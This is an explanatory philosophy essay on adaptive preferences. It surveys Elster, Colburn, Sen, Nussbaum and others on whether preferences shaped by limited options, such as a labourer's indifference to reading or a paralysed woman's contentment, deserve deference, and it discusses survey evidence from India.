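# Adaptive preferences and whether values formed by circumstance deserve deference

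## What an adaptive preference is and what deference to it would mean

An adaptive preference is a preference someone holds because the favoured option is available and the alternatives are not. People who cannot get a thing often stop wanting it, and people with only one way of life open to them often come to like it best. This matters because much moral theory, and most of welfare economics, measures how well people are doing by whether they get what they want. If people's wants adjust to what is available, deprived people may score well on this measure. Outsiders can make the opposite error of assuming that anyone who likes a life they themselves would hate must have settled for it.

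The usual illustration of an adaptive preference is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox sees grapes on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks off saying they are sour anyway. La Fontaine retold the fable in French verse and ended by asking, rather in the fox's favour, whether this was not better than complaining. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the phenomenon its modern name in *Sour Grapes* (1983).

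The fable does not quite fit the definition, as the philosopher Richard Holton notes in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. The fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour, and tasting them would correct him. The case is harder if he instead loses his taste for grapes, or comes to want not to eat them, because he then has what he wants and is not mistaken about anything.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a lesbian woman in Britain in 2012, two years before she could legally marry a woman, who comes to prefer staying unmarried because she cannot marry the person she loves. Similarly, a teenager who prefers music to philosophy comes to prefer philosophy after discovering a lack of talent for music and a gift for philosophy. Pettigrew distinguishes such cases from that of a gay man in a strict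 religious community who might prefer a relationship with a woman and keeping his community to a relationship with a man and expulsion. He has weighed two bundles, and his underlying taste has not changed. His preference is adaptive only if he comes to prefer the relationship with a woman in itself, whatever happens to his place in the community. Adaptation therefore changes how a person ranks the options themselves, in response to the option set, meaning the options the person can in fact choose or believes to be open.

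### Why satisfied wants are a doubtful measure

Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, the family of views on which the right act or policy is the one that produces the most welfare. Many utilitarians measure a person's welfare by how far that person gets what he or she wants. Elster observed that a utilitarian of this kind finds no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since the fox thinks them sour. But the fox thinks them sour because he is convinced he will never have them, so it is hard to cite his opinion as a reason for keeping him away. In the essay version of *Sour Grapes* (1982), Elster held that every variety of utilitarianism faces this problem, whether it judges single acts or general rules, uses totals or averages, and considers strengths of preference or only rankings. The problem lies in the preferences themselves, so combining them differently does not solve it.

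A small example shows how bad things could get. A government can build a school in a remote village (policy 1) or leave the village without one (policy 2). Let u₁ stand for the villagers' preferences after some years with the school and u₂ for their preferences after some years without it. If their wants adapt fully, then

u₁(1) > u₁(2), and u₂(2) > u₂(1).

The villagers end up preferring whichever policy the government picks. If the government is told to do what people prefer, and goes by the preferences they end up with, either policy qualifies, so the instruction gives no guidance. Holton describes this as the first of two complaints in Elster, that people with infinitely adaptive wants will be satisfied by anything. Real wants adapt only partly, so the instruction gives some guidance, but that guidance is biased. The more thoroughly people have got used to going without, the smaller their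 loss appears in a count of satisfied wants.

The other complaint rests on the intuition that even a fox who makes the best of things would have been better off with the grapes. Most readers will agree about the fox, though a Stoic or a Buddhist might not agree about people in general. Both traditions recommend deliberately fitting one's desires to the world, which Elster calls character planning and considers quite rational. He contrasts it with the fox's case, where a causal process changes the fox's desires without its awareness.

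### Why influence alone cannot disqualify a preference

Disregarding all adaptive preferences would leave very few that count. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, grants that in one sense all preferences are adaptive, because people form them in light of what they can reasonably expect to have and what they are able to do. Begon borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's example of children who dream of being the best opera singer or basketball player in the world. By adulthood they have mostly let the dream go, often without noticing. Nobody thinks this makes their more modest adult ambitions suspect. Pettigrew considers what disregarding adaptive preferences would mean for personal liberty. Normally others should not interfere with what a person chooses to do, provided it is not immoral. If choices lost that protection whenever limited options had shaped them, hardly anyone's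 choices would be protected, even among the most privileged.

Adaptation can improve a person's values. Pettigrew imagines a society that lets boys grow up without criticism or restraint, because it believes men have innate moral wisdom, but restrains girls whenever they are selfish or cruel. The girls adapt to the restraints, come to value them, and end up with better values than the boys.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further and argues that if the standard examples are troubling, it cannot be because they are adaptive. But the commonness of adaptation shows only that adaptation alone is not enough to discredit a preference. Adaptation combined with something else, such as ignorance of the alternative or an injustice that removed it, might still discredit it.

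Some of the confusion here comes from how the term is used. Begon notes in a later chapter, *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, that writers on the subject often reserve it for adaptations that are in some way unreliable, so calling a preference adaptive already implies a judgment against it. On the neutral definition, the term only describes how a preference formed, and anyone who wants to discount the preference needs a further reason.

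### Two cases

Consider two invented people.

A labourer grew up in a place where he was denied schooling, and he cannot read. When asked whether he would like to learn, he says he has no wish to.

A woman becomes paralysed at thirty. Five years later she says that she values her life as it is and would not trade it.

The woman and the labourer both have fewer options than most people around them, and both decline what they lack. A suspicious listener could hear either answer as sour grapes. But the woman is comparing two lives she has lived, since she walked for thirty years and has been paralysed for five. The labourer has never read a page, so he can report only that he has no wish to read.

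She may also value her present life because living it has shown her what it is like and what is good in it, an explanation that isn't available for the labourer's answer. This experiential learning makes it hard to sort preferences by their causes, because the event that closed off her old life also put her in a position to learn about the new one. She would give the same answer if she had merely resigned herself. The labourer has no doubt learned a great deal from his life too, about work, weather and the people he lives among, but he has had no experience of reading to learn from.

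### What makes a life go well

How much either answer matters depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into the standard three kinds.

According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. On this view, if the paralysed woman enjoys her days, her enjoyment counts in full, however she came by it. The labourer would be better off learning to read if reading would add more pleasure to his life than the lessons would take away.

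Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They became dominant with welfare economics, since choices reveal desires and pleasure is hard to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of preference, few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a person's life go better.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If knowledge is on the list, the labourer is missing something good despite his indifference to it. Critics call such theories elitist, and some defenders reply with a hybrid theory on which the listed goods benefit a person only when they please or satisfy him or her.

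Adaptive preferences pose the greatest problem for desire theories. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. Having no conception of either job, he stays. His desire is satisfied, yet one of the other lives might have been better for him. The natural revision is to count what people would want if they were fully informed. But according to the encyclopedia, this is still a desire theory only if it requires that the person actually have the desire. Suppose the labourer would long to read if he knew what reading was like, but does not long to now. On the revised theory, teaching him would not yet benefit him. Anyone who says it would has adopted an objective list theory.

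### Four questions about deference

To defer to a preference is to treat a person's own valuation as settling, or strongly supporting, a judgment about that person's life. "Should we defer?" sounds like a single question, but it runs together at least four:

- Is the preference good evidence of what benefits the person?
- Does satisfying it add to the person's well-being?
- Does it fix what others owe the person?
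- May others override it?

It is easy to slide from treating satisfied preferences as evidence of well-being to treating them as well-being itself. Heathwood's *Desire-fulfillment theory* recounts a similar shift in economics, in which economists who held the first view gave way to others who held the second. John Harsanyi, one of the later group, wrote that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". On Harsanyi's principle, the labourer cannot be wrong about what is good for him, at least if his wants are as he reports them. If a preference is only evidence, we can ask what the person was in a position to know. The labourer is poorly placed to judge reading but very well placed to judge his own working day. The woman is far better placed to know what her life is like than people who have only imagined it, who tend to rate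 such conditions lower than those who live with them do, a gap known as the disability paradox.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. Some experiences change what a person cares about. Afterwards, the life the person has adapted to may be better for them than the alternative would now be, even though their earlier self would have done better with a different life. The woman may therefore be right not to trade at thirty-five, and she may still have had good reason at twenty-nine to avoid the injury. People who cite her contentment as proof that paralysis involves no loss, or cite the loss as proof that her contentment is false, fail to distinguish between these two points in time.

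Begon distinguishes between preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests and preferences that are a poor guide to what someone is owed. A preference can be a poor guide to one but not the other. A kidnap victim who has grown attached to the captor and does not want release has a preference that is a poor guide to both. The fox's preference is a poor guide only to his interests, since nobody owes him grapes. A mother in a poor household who prefers to go short so that her children can eat may understand her interests well, if she cares more about her children than about herself or expects to depend on them in old age. That does not mean she is entitled to less food than a man who complains. Likewise, the labourer may judge correctly at fifty that lessons would bring him little, but that does not mean he was not owed a school at seven, or that the next child is owed less.

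The woman's case is less clear. Begon works within the capability approach, which says that justice guarantees everyone certain central opportunities, and proposes not to count a preference as evidence of what a person is entitled to if they formed it without those opportunities. Elsewhere in the same paper, the condition is that the person has never *experienced* the opportunity they reject. The labourer meets both conditions. The woman formed her preference after she lost the use of her legs, but she had walked for thirty years before that, so she may meet the first condition but not the second. Whether she meets the first depends on the details of her situation, because Begon thinks a wheelchair can supply the central opportunity of mobility but also counts severe paralysis among the conditions that unavoidably take central opportunities away. In either case, a city cannot work out whether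 it owes her a ramp from the fact that she values her life.

Overriding someone needs a separate justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. A person could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still strictly oppose forcing it on anyone. Begon expects most capability theorists to stop short of compulsion too, because forcing people to use an opportunity either defeats its own purpose or violates their autonomy. If a council thinks the labourer has no idea what he is missing, it has a reason to open a free evening class and tell him about it more than once, but it would need a different and much stronger argument to make him attend. Similarly, a surgeon who could cure the woman's paralysis would still have to ask her before operating, even if he doubted everything she said about her life.

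## Judging a preference by how it was formed

If adaptation alone does not discredit a preference, a fault in how the person formed it might. We already judge beliefs this way. A forecast of rain may turn out right, but we stop relying on it once we learn that the forecaster flipped a coin. A formation test likewise judges a preference by the process that produced it and leaves open whether the thing preferred is any good. Elster makes this kind of objection when he says the fox's want is not autonomous, meaning roughly that the fox did not set it for himself.

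### Elster's mechanism

The process starts when someone wants a thing they cannot get. Wanting it is uncomfortable, and the discomfort would end only if they stopped wanting it. A psychological drive then removes the want "behind my back", as Elster puts it.

Elster thinks people usually adapt by devaluing what they can't have rather than by valuing what they can have more highly, and that they tend to overshoot. An applicant rejected by a firm needs only to like some other job as much, but instead she says she would refuse to work there even if the firm asked her. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, suggests that this happens because the person cultivates a dislike of the unattainable thing and dwells on its defects whenever it comes to mind, so the dislike can grow well beyond what peace of mind requires. The old desire survives beneath the dislike, which may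 disappear within hours if the firm reconsiders.

Character planning has the same starting point, but the person sees the problem and sets out to want something else. The fox falls short of this. According to the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, in an epigraph to the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire, but he has only deceived himself about the grapes. In Elster's view, planners tend to raise the value of what they can have, which leaves them better off than people who only lower the value of what they can't. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out that this distinction is hard to state in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero and so cannot tell a rise in the value of bread from a fall in the value of cake.

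Elster also came to doubt how much people can shape their own characters by planning. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he corrects his earlier enthusiasm for this idea and finds hubris in the belief that one can be master of one's soul.

Precommitment changes a person's options but not their wants. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't go to the sirens when, as he expects, he wants to. Real cases can involve changes to both options and wants, as Mongin notes in discussing Elster's examples. A soldier who asks for a posting to the front gives up the option of staying safe. He may also hope that having no way out will make him braver, in which case he is deliberately starting an adaptation that will then continue by itself.

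Learning is harder to distinguish from what happens to the fox, because it also changes what a person wants without any plan. Elster separates the two by whether the change lasts when the options change. The fox might want the grapes again as soon as someone lowered the branch, but a person who has learned what something is like does not unlearn it. Habits are also hard to reverse, however, so a farmer who has worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside may be choosing with full knowledge of both, or acting from a habit that is something like an addiction.

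### Elster's checks on a want

Elster admits he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list processes that undermine a want's autonomy, but he won't say that every want formed without them is autonomous. He does offer some partial checks for adaptation.

One test is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If I want to do something, and know that I am free to do it or not, then necessity did not shape my want. This conclusion seems hasty, since wants can outlast the circumstances that produced them. A man just out of prison is free to sleep in a large room, but he may still want a small one.

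A person's other wants also provide indirect evidence. Someone who wants many things they can't have evidently doesn't give up a want whenever it becomes inconvenient. That is some reason to trust their preference even for something they could not have refused.

The most exact of the checks is a rule against reversals. Let P₁ stand for "is strictly preferred to" when the person has option set S₁, and P₂ for the same relation when the person has option set S₂. Then there should be no two options x and y for which

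x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Elster allows a preference to fade into indifference when an option disappears, and indifference to become a preference when the option becomes available, but he does not allow a preference to reverse. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before he turned away from the grapes, he should still prefer them afterwards. In one of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to rank being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. If he had only become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with a truly Stoic mastery of himself.

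Elster's own main example breaks this rule. Imagine people in a pre-industrial society who prefer it to both an industrial society and a richer industrial one. Once their society industrialises, they prefer it to their old one, but they would like the richer one even more, and not having it frustrates them so much that they are less satisfied than before. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to wish that they had never industrialised. Elster finds this unacceptable. These people have stopped fitting their wants to what they have, and he thinks some gains in autonomy must be worth some loss of welfare, or else we should be content to solve social problems with tranquillisers.

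But as Mongin observes, the same people once ranked x above y and now rank y above x. They count as more autonomous because what they want most lies beyond their options, but less autonomous because their ranking has flipped. Mongin also asks how anyone in x could have ranked an industrial society when nobody had seen one. If they couldn't, or did it badly, they may have changed their ranking simply because they learned what such a society was like, and the rule against reversals doesn't allow for that.

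### Colburn's repair

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster runs into difficulties because he treats autonomy as whatever remains once we set aside the wants that bad processes have produced. We would need to know what autonomy is to know which processes are bad. This problem matters most for Elster's contrast between adaptive preferences and character planning, since both leave people with wants that fit their options. Colburn finds three versions of the contrast in Elster and rejects them all.

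Elster sometimes describes adaptation as purely causal and planning as something a person does deliberately. But planning has causes too, since planners are subject to the laws of nature.

Elsewhere he seems to mean that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. But people form most of their preferences without noticing. Hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a desire for lunch or for sleep at the end of the day, and it would be odd to doubt that those desires are autonomous.

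He also writes that drives shape adaptive preferences, while planners act on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. This version looks better because it fits the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's influential theory that autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's ordinary wants and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order ones. Colburn has a counterexample in each direction. In one, someone who is always ravenous might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food in order to eat more, which is planning in the service of a drive.

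The other counterexample is the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband to a degrading degree. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants not to have disobedient wants, and this higher-order want leads her to suppress her dislike of the dishes without realising it. She has planned her character, according to the version of the contrast that looked promising. Friedman thinks the wife might be more autonomous if she kept the dislike and tried to change her wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that this wish could be adaptive too, a reaction to how little her society offers an independent-minded woman. So a preference doesn't gain authority merely by being about other preferences.

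Colburn bases his own account on a different idea of autonomy, that of deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself requires both endorsement and independence. A person endorses something if she would judge it valuable on reflection, even if she never reflects on it. A gifted pianist who goes into cancer research can endorse that career without ever having compared it with music. A person is independent if her reflection is free of influences that would mean she was not really the one deciding.

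Everyone's values have influences behind them, so Colburn has to say which influences are objectionable. His answer is covert influences, those that could not go on explaining a commitment if the person knew about them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They suppose they want it because ice cream is nice. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may still want it, but the explanation has to change. Either they find their own reason for eating ice cream, or they disown the desire and are left with a craving. Similarly, the fox cannot go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them.

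This handles the counterexamples to the simpler contrast, since learning why one is hungry doesn't stop the hunger. It is less clear that it covers adaptation in general. The woman in Pettigrew's example, who in 2012 prefers to stay unmarried because she can't legally marry a woman, might know exactly why she feels as she does. A person can sincerely say "I couldn't have it, and wanting it was making me miserable, so I'm glad I stopped", but not "They are sour because I can't reach them". Colburn's condition therefore works well where someone has acquired a convenient belief about the object, but much less well where their taste has simply changed, which Holton thought the harder case to criticise. Colburn calls adaptation always covert, but that is because he uses the term only for changes that people make unconsciously.

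A preference formed openly can also be troubling. Colburn mentions the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which a person with very few options consciously sets out to get rid of every desire that would make her unhappy. She hides nothing from herself, so Colburn's condition gives no ground for objecting, but many people would still find her case more disturbing than the fox's.

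### Reasons, endorsement and the Stoics

Other philosophers look for the difference in what a person now thinks, because evidence of that is easier to find. Luc Bovens proposed testing whether the person's reasons have changed along with the ranking. Suppose a chemist misses out on a post in Paris, takes one in a small town, and says she prefers it. If she still thinks that a big city and a large laboratory make a job good, her ranking of these two jobs no longer fits her views about jobs in general. If she had planned the change, she would have come to care more about quiet or about knowing her students, and would rank other jobs differently too. Asking her what makes a job good, or how she ranks other jobs, could therefore help distinguish the two cases.

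Zimmerman replied that a thorough self-deceiver would pass the test. In his example, a fox persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. This gives the fox a general reason that supports his ranking, but he acquired it through the same self-deception that made the original fox ridiculous.

In Breakey's account, Donald Bruckner judges an adaptive preference by whether the person can autonomously keep it, however they acquired it. He considers the preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. She has long been free of them, loves the game, and would feel a real loss if anyone stopped her playing. It would be strange to tell her that her love of tennis doesn't count because of how it began.

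The wife in Friedman's example also passes Bruckner's test. If she examined her willingness to wash the dishes, she would approve of it because it suits the kind of person she wants to be. The problem is that whatever adapted her wants also adapted the standard she would judge them by. One could require better-informed reflection, but hardly anyone could consider everything relevant about the alternatives. If any reflection is enough, people can endorse wants that are plainly confused.

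Breakey uses the test to defend what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. This means giving up a desire because, in one's circumstances, having it does not make for happiness. Unattainable desires bring anxiety about things one can't control, and then disappointment. Some are painful to have, and they take time and effort away from desires that one could satisfy. Giving them up can also make a person freer. Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave, taught that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. Elster had already made an exception for deliberate Stoic training. Breakey extends this to people who tell themselves to grow up, or burn an old lover's photographs, with at least some idea of what they are doing. He includes even largely unconscious changes, provided the person is aware at some level that pursuing the thing is not working.

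This is different from the fox's error. The fox concludes that the grapes are bad, when he has learned only that he would be happier not wanting them. It is also different from resignation, in which people still want something but stop acting on that preference or mentioning it, because they have come to believe that nothing they do will get it or that what they want doesn't matter.

Breakey's defence depends on the person having understood their circumstances correctly. Epictetus describes fourteen-year-old girls who notice that men value them only for the pleasure they give, and so begin to adorn themselves and place all their hopes in that. They have adapted to what looks like their best chance of happiness, without knowing that there are other sources of happiness or that this one won't last long. Breakey expects misguided adaptations like theirs to fail Bruckner's test. That seems optimistic,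 because a girl who has never heard of another way to live could reflect for years without thinking of one.

### Is adaptation the fault?

We can test Dorsey's claim that adaptation cannot be what makes the familiar examples troubling by changing one feature of a case at a time.

First, the apparent fault can be present without adaptation. If the grapes were within the fox's reach and a crow falsely told him they were sour, he would be as wrong about them as before. Crisp's cinema audience is already an example, since the influence on them is covert even though nobody has closed off any option and the ice cream is on sale in the foyer. If the wife in Friedman's example had had every opportunity in life but a very strict father, her wish to be obedient would be no less worrying.

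A preference can also adapt without any fault in how it forms. Pettigrew's teenager turns from music to philosophy after discovering a gift for philosophy but not for music. If the teenager has tried both and knows why the preference changed, it is hard to object. Across these cases, a preference is suspect when, and only when, error, concealment or indoctrination helped form it. Some philosophers would add injustice in how the person lost the other options, but that wrong can also be described without mentioning adaptation. So far, the cases seem to support Dorsey's view that adaptation itself is not the problem.

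The argument is weaker when we are using a preference as evidence. Suppose that someone living life A tells us she prefers it to life B. How far this supports the view that A is better for her depends on a ratio:

probability that she would say so if A were better ÷ probability that she would say so if B were better.

To use invented figures, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2 if she could choose either life and has tried both. The ratio is then 4.5, which is fairly strong support. If A is her only option and people's wants adapt completely, she would say the same thing either way, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and her answer gives no support. With partial adaptation, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.8, for a ratio of about 1.2.

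Here the adaptation itself weakens the evidence, even if she has made no mistake and nobody has manipulated her. Dorsey could reply that the real fault is insensitivity, meaning that her answer would have been the same whichever life was better, and that a drug that made people love wherever they happened to be would have the same effect. That is true, but adaptation to a single option is one of the most common ways for an answer to become insensitive, so anyone deciding how much to rely on a preference still has reason to ask about adaptation. A ratio of 1 also doesn't support the opposite conclusion. We know only as much about her two lives as we did before she spoke, so outsiders who discount her answer have not shown that B is better.

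### The labourer and the paralysed woman

Elster's rule against reversals gives odd results for the two people in the earlier example. Before her injury the woman would presumably have ranked walking above paralysis. Now she would not trade her life for the old one, so her ranking has reversed and the rule counts against it, even though she has lived both ways. The labourer has never wanted to read and has had the same options all his life. He has no earlier ranking to compare with his present one, so the rule does not count against his preference, although he has never experienced the alternative.

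Freedom to do otherwise is no better as a test. If the council opens a free evening class and the labourer turns it down, he meets the condition, even though decades without a school shaped his refusal. The woman can't choose to walk, so she can never meet it. Looking at their other wants is more helpful. If she is furious about the steps at the town hall and still badly wants a job that nobody will give her, she is not someone who stops wanting whatever she can't have. The same is true of the labourer if he has spent his life wanting land he can't afford.

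We might apply Colburn's condition by telling each of them the unflattering explanation for their preference, but their replies may not settle whether the condition is met. Told that he has no wish to read because nobody taught him, the labourer may cheerfully agree and add that at fifty he has better uses for his evenings. If the woman hears that she values her life because she couldn't get the old one back, she may describe her work and the friends she has made since. Both replies sound reasonable, but the condition concerns what explained the preference before anyone asked, and experiments on rationalization suggest that people can produce good reasons on request.

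Bovens would ask about neighbouring cases. If the labourer walks four miles to have his letters read to him and boasts of his granddaughter's schooling, he values reading, and his lack of interest in learning may be a sensible judgment about lessons at his age, of the kind Breakey defends. If he tells his granddaughter that books are a waste of time, he is closer to the fox. It's also possible that he would love to read but thinks a man like him has no business wanting to. In that case his answer expresses resignation, and deferring to it means deferring to a preference he doesn't have.

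Both would probably endorse their preferences on reflection, but her endorsement counts for more because she has lived both ways and he has not. She would still have that knowledge even if her preference had a disreputable history. She might have spent the first year running down her old life to stop missing it, telling herself that she had never much liked hiking, and then by the fifth year found things she valued in her new life. A formation test requires a single explanation of her preference, and this history gives at least two. It is more useful to ask whether she would still refuse the trade if she admitted that she had loved hiking.

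## Sen and Nussbaum on preferences formed in poverty, and what surveys show

The labourer has never wanted to read, and his lack of interest largely passes the formation tests. Many people would still say that he is missing something, and that his lack of interest is a poor reason for leaving things as they are. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defend this judgment by looking much more at what a person lacks than at how the person came to accept it.

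### Sen's argument

Like Elster, Sen criticizes measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desire, but he has in mind people who have been poor for a long time. Sen (1987) points out in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that such people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or without hope that it will. It then makes sense for them to enjoy "small mercies" and to want only what seems feasible, because this protects them from constant disappointment. Unlike Elster's fox, they need not be deceiving themselves.

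Suppose a comfortable woman wants ten things and has eight of them, while a destitute woman has learned to want only two and has both. If we measure welfare by the share of desires satisfied, the destitute woman has the higher welfare. Sen thinks this result should embarrass utilitarians. In his view, someone who is underfed and overworked is badly deprived, even if she scores well on this measure.

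In some places, people may even lack a clear idea of their own welfare. Observers of rural India had reported that a typical village woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that these perceptions change when women enter politics or take paid work outside the home. He adds that a woman who thinks only of her family's welfare is less likely to object when the men get more of the food and medical care, which helps keep the division unequal. Hunger and illness also harm her whether or not she has a view about her welfare.

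Population figures give some idea of how large such harms can be without relying on self-reports. When Sen wrote, there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in the less developed countries taken together and 93 in India. If India had had Africa's ratio of 102, it would have had about 30 million more women for the same number of men.

Sen proposes judging well-being by functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, taking part in community life or appearing in public without shame. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished because they could choose to eat.

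Measuring income would also avoid relying on what people have learned to want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen objects to this measure because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A pregnant woman needs more food than other people to be equally well nourished, and a disabled person may need special equipment to get around.

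The argument from small mercies does not establish the capability approach by itself. A hedonist could accept every fact about the destitute woman and still say that her life is going well if she is as happy as she seems. To resist this, Sen has to hold that being well nourished matters for its own sake, which is a claim about what is good for people that no fact about how desires adapt can prove. This claim also raises the question of which capabilities matter most, which Sen has generally left to public discussion and Nussbaum answers with a list.

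### Nussbaum's content test

Nussbaum's list has ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each. Literacy comes under senses, imagination and thought, and the right to own property comes under control over one's environment.

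Nussbaum's list of central capabilities provides a content test, which judges a preference by whether it is for something good for the person. A preference is suspect if it accepts the lack of a central capability. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that the list goes against the preferences of men who wanted to deny these capabilities to women, and that it also contains many items that women through the ages have not wanted for themselves.

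In practice, Nussbaum's test considers both what people want and how they came to want it. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes the preferences Nussbaum finds suspect as those of people who do not want something on Nussbaum's list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unthinking habit has deformed what they want. But unlike Elster, who has no such list, Nussbaum uses hers to decide which preferences to investigate.

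The two approaches therefore disagree about particular people. The fox fails Elster's test, but Nussbaum has no objection to his preference because eating grapes is not a central capability. They also disagree about a woman who has never expected to own property, knows that the law forbids it, thinks the law is fair and has never wanted things otherwise. Elster's mechanism does not apply to her because it starts from a frustrated desire, which she has never had. Nussbaum thinks her acceptance should clearly carry little weight when people decide what the law should be.

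Nussbaum makes only capability the political goal, so the labourer could still turn down his evening class. But Robeyns points out that this brings back the original problem. A person may have an opportunity but believe that it isn't really open to her, or that someone like her shouldn't take it. If she turns it down, an official who looks only at her capabilities will record a free choice. Sen's preference for public discussion has the same problem, since a group that has learned to aim low may leave off the list things it thinks it can't get.

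The obvious objection to a content test is that it assumes the answer. Under the test, the woman's acceptance of the property law is suspect because owning property is a central capability. But she and her neighbours don't want to own property, and we can't justify calling it central by appealing to what people want, because the test has already excluded the preferences that disagree. Any list could be defended this way. A religious government could put piety on its list and treat indifference to piety as a sign of a deformed upbringing.

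Nussbaum has two replies, which she develops in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One is that she revised the list through years of discussion with people in different countries, including women's groups in India, and found wide agreement across otherwise very different traditions. This is some evidence against the charge that the list expresses only the tastes of Western academics. But people who join such discussions are usually more educated and politically active than those who don't, so the agreement may come mostly from people who already have the capabilities on the list.

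Her other reply is that people rarely give up a central capability once they have it. Women who have learned to read do not want to be illiterate again. Nearly all people move in this same direction, which we would not expect if the old and new preferences were both just habits.

This argument is better because it relies on people who have experienced both conditions, but its force varies from one capability to another. Few people go back to being illiterate, but that is partly because reading is hard to unlearn. A woman who has opened a bank account can close it again, so it means more if she keeps it. Persistence also isn't sufficient evidence that the new condition is better, since people rarely give up heroin either. The argument works best when people can go back, know what going back would involve, and still don't. Field experiments that supply jobs or role models come closer to meeting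 these conditions than anecdotes do.

The reply from experience also undermines the content test as a complete account. If we trust the list because people who have lived both ways prefer it, we should also listen to such people when they disagree with it. The paralysed woman has lived both ways and would not trade. Nussbaum counts being able to move freely from place to place as part of bodily integrity, so a strict content test has to treat the woman's answer as suspect unless a wheelchair and good ramps are enough to give her that capability. Her experience of both lives is a reason to believe her. Feminist critics raise the related worry that the test portrays deprived women as poor judges of their own lives.

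### What exactly shrinks

Neither philosopher's argument establishes how often poverty changes people in this way. To find out, we need to separate three changes that the phrase "small mercies" covers. Poor people might complain less, aspire to less, or come to feel better about how they live.

These three changes can occur separately. A tenant may stop reporting a leaking roof because the landlord never comes, and still be just as miserable about it. A girl may give up the idea of university and resent it for years. The changes also distort different measures of welfare. If people only complain less, their feelings are unchanged, and a more patient interviewer might discover them. Lower aspirations distort any measure of satisfied desire, as in the case of the destitute woman. An accurate measure of happiness would fail to detect deprivation only if feelings changed, so Sen's argument against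 hedonism depends on the third change.

### Widows, widowers and the health of Indian states

Some of Sen's best-known evidence comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2022) describes it as the country's first public health survey. Lal and Seal published the report in 1949 as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In Sen's account of the results, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. For indifferent health alone, which depends more on the respondent's own judgment than definite illness does, the figures were 45.6% of widowers and 0% of widows.

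Widows in rural Bengal were among the worst treated people in the country, and Sen finds it incredible that they were so much healthier than widowers. He concludes that they had quietly accepted their condition. That is plausible, but the figures don't show what kind of acceptance it was. The widows may have thought constant weakness was normal, or they may have felt ill but considered it improper to tell an official. A figure of exactly zero also raises questions about how the interviewers collected the answers. Srinivasan and colleagues note that in such surveys one member of a household often answers for another. Widows also don't always report less illness than widowers. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, older widows reported about 13% more illness than older widowers.

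Sen's other example compares two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar, with the United States. Kerala, in the south, had India's highest literacy and a life expectancy of about 74 years. Sen (2002) observes in *Health: perception versus observation* that it also had by far the highest rate of self-reported illness in India, even when he compared people of the same age. Bihar, with very poor schools and medical services, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported the same diseases at higher rates than people in Kerala. Judged by self-reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the sickest. Sen's explanation is that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising their illnesses, while people in Bihar may take treatable conditions for a natural part of life.

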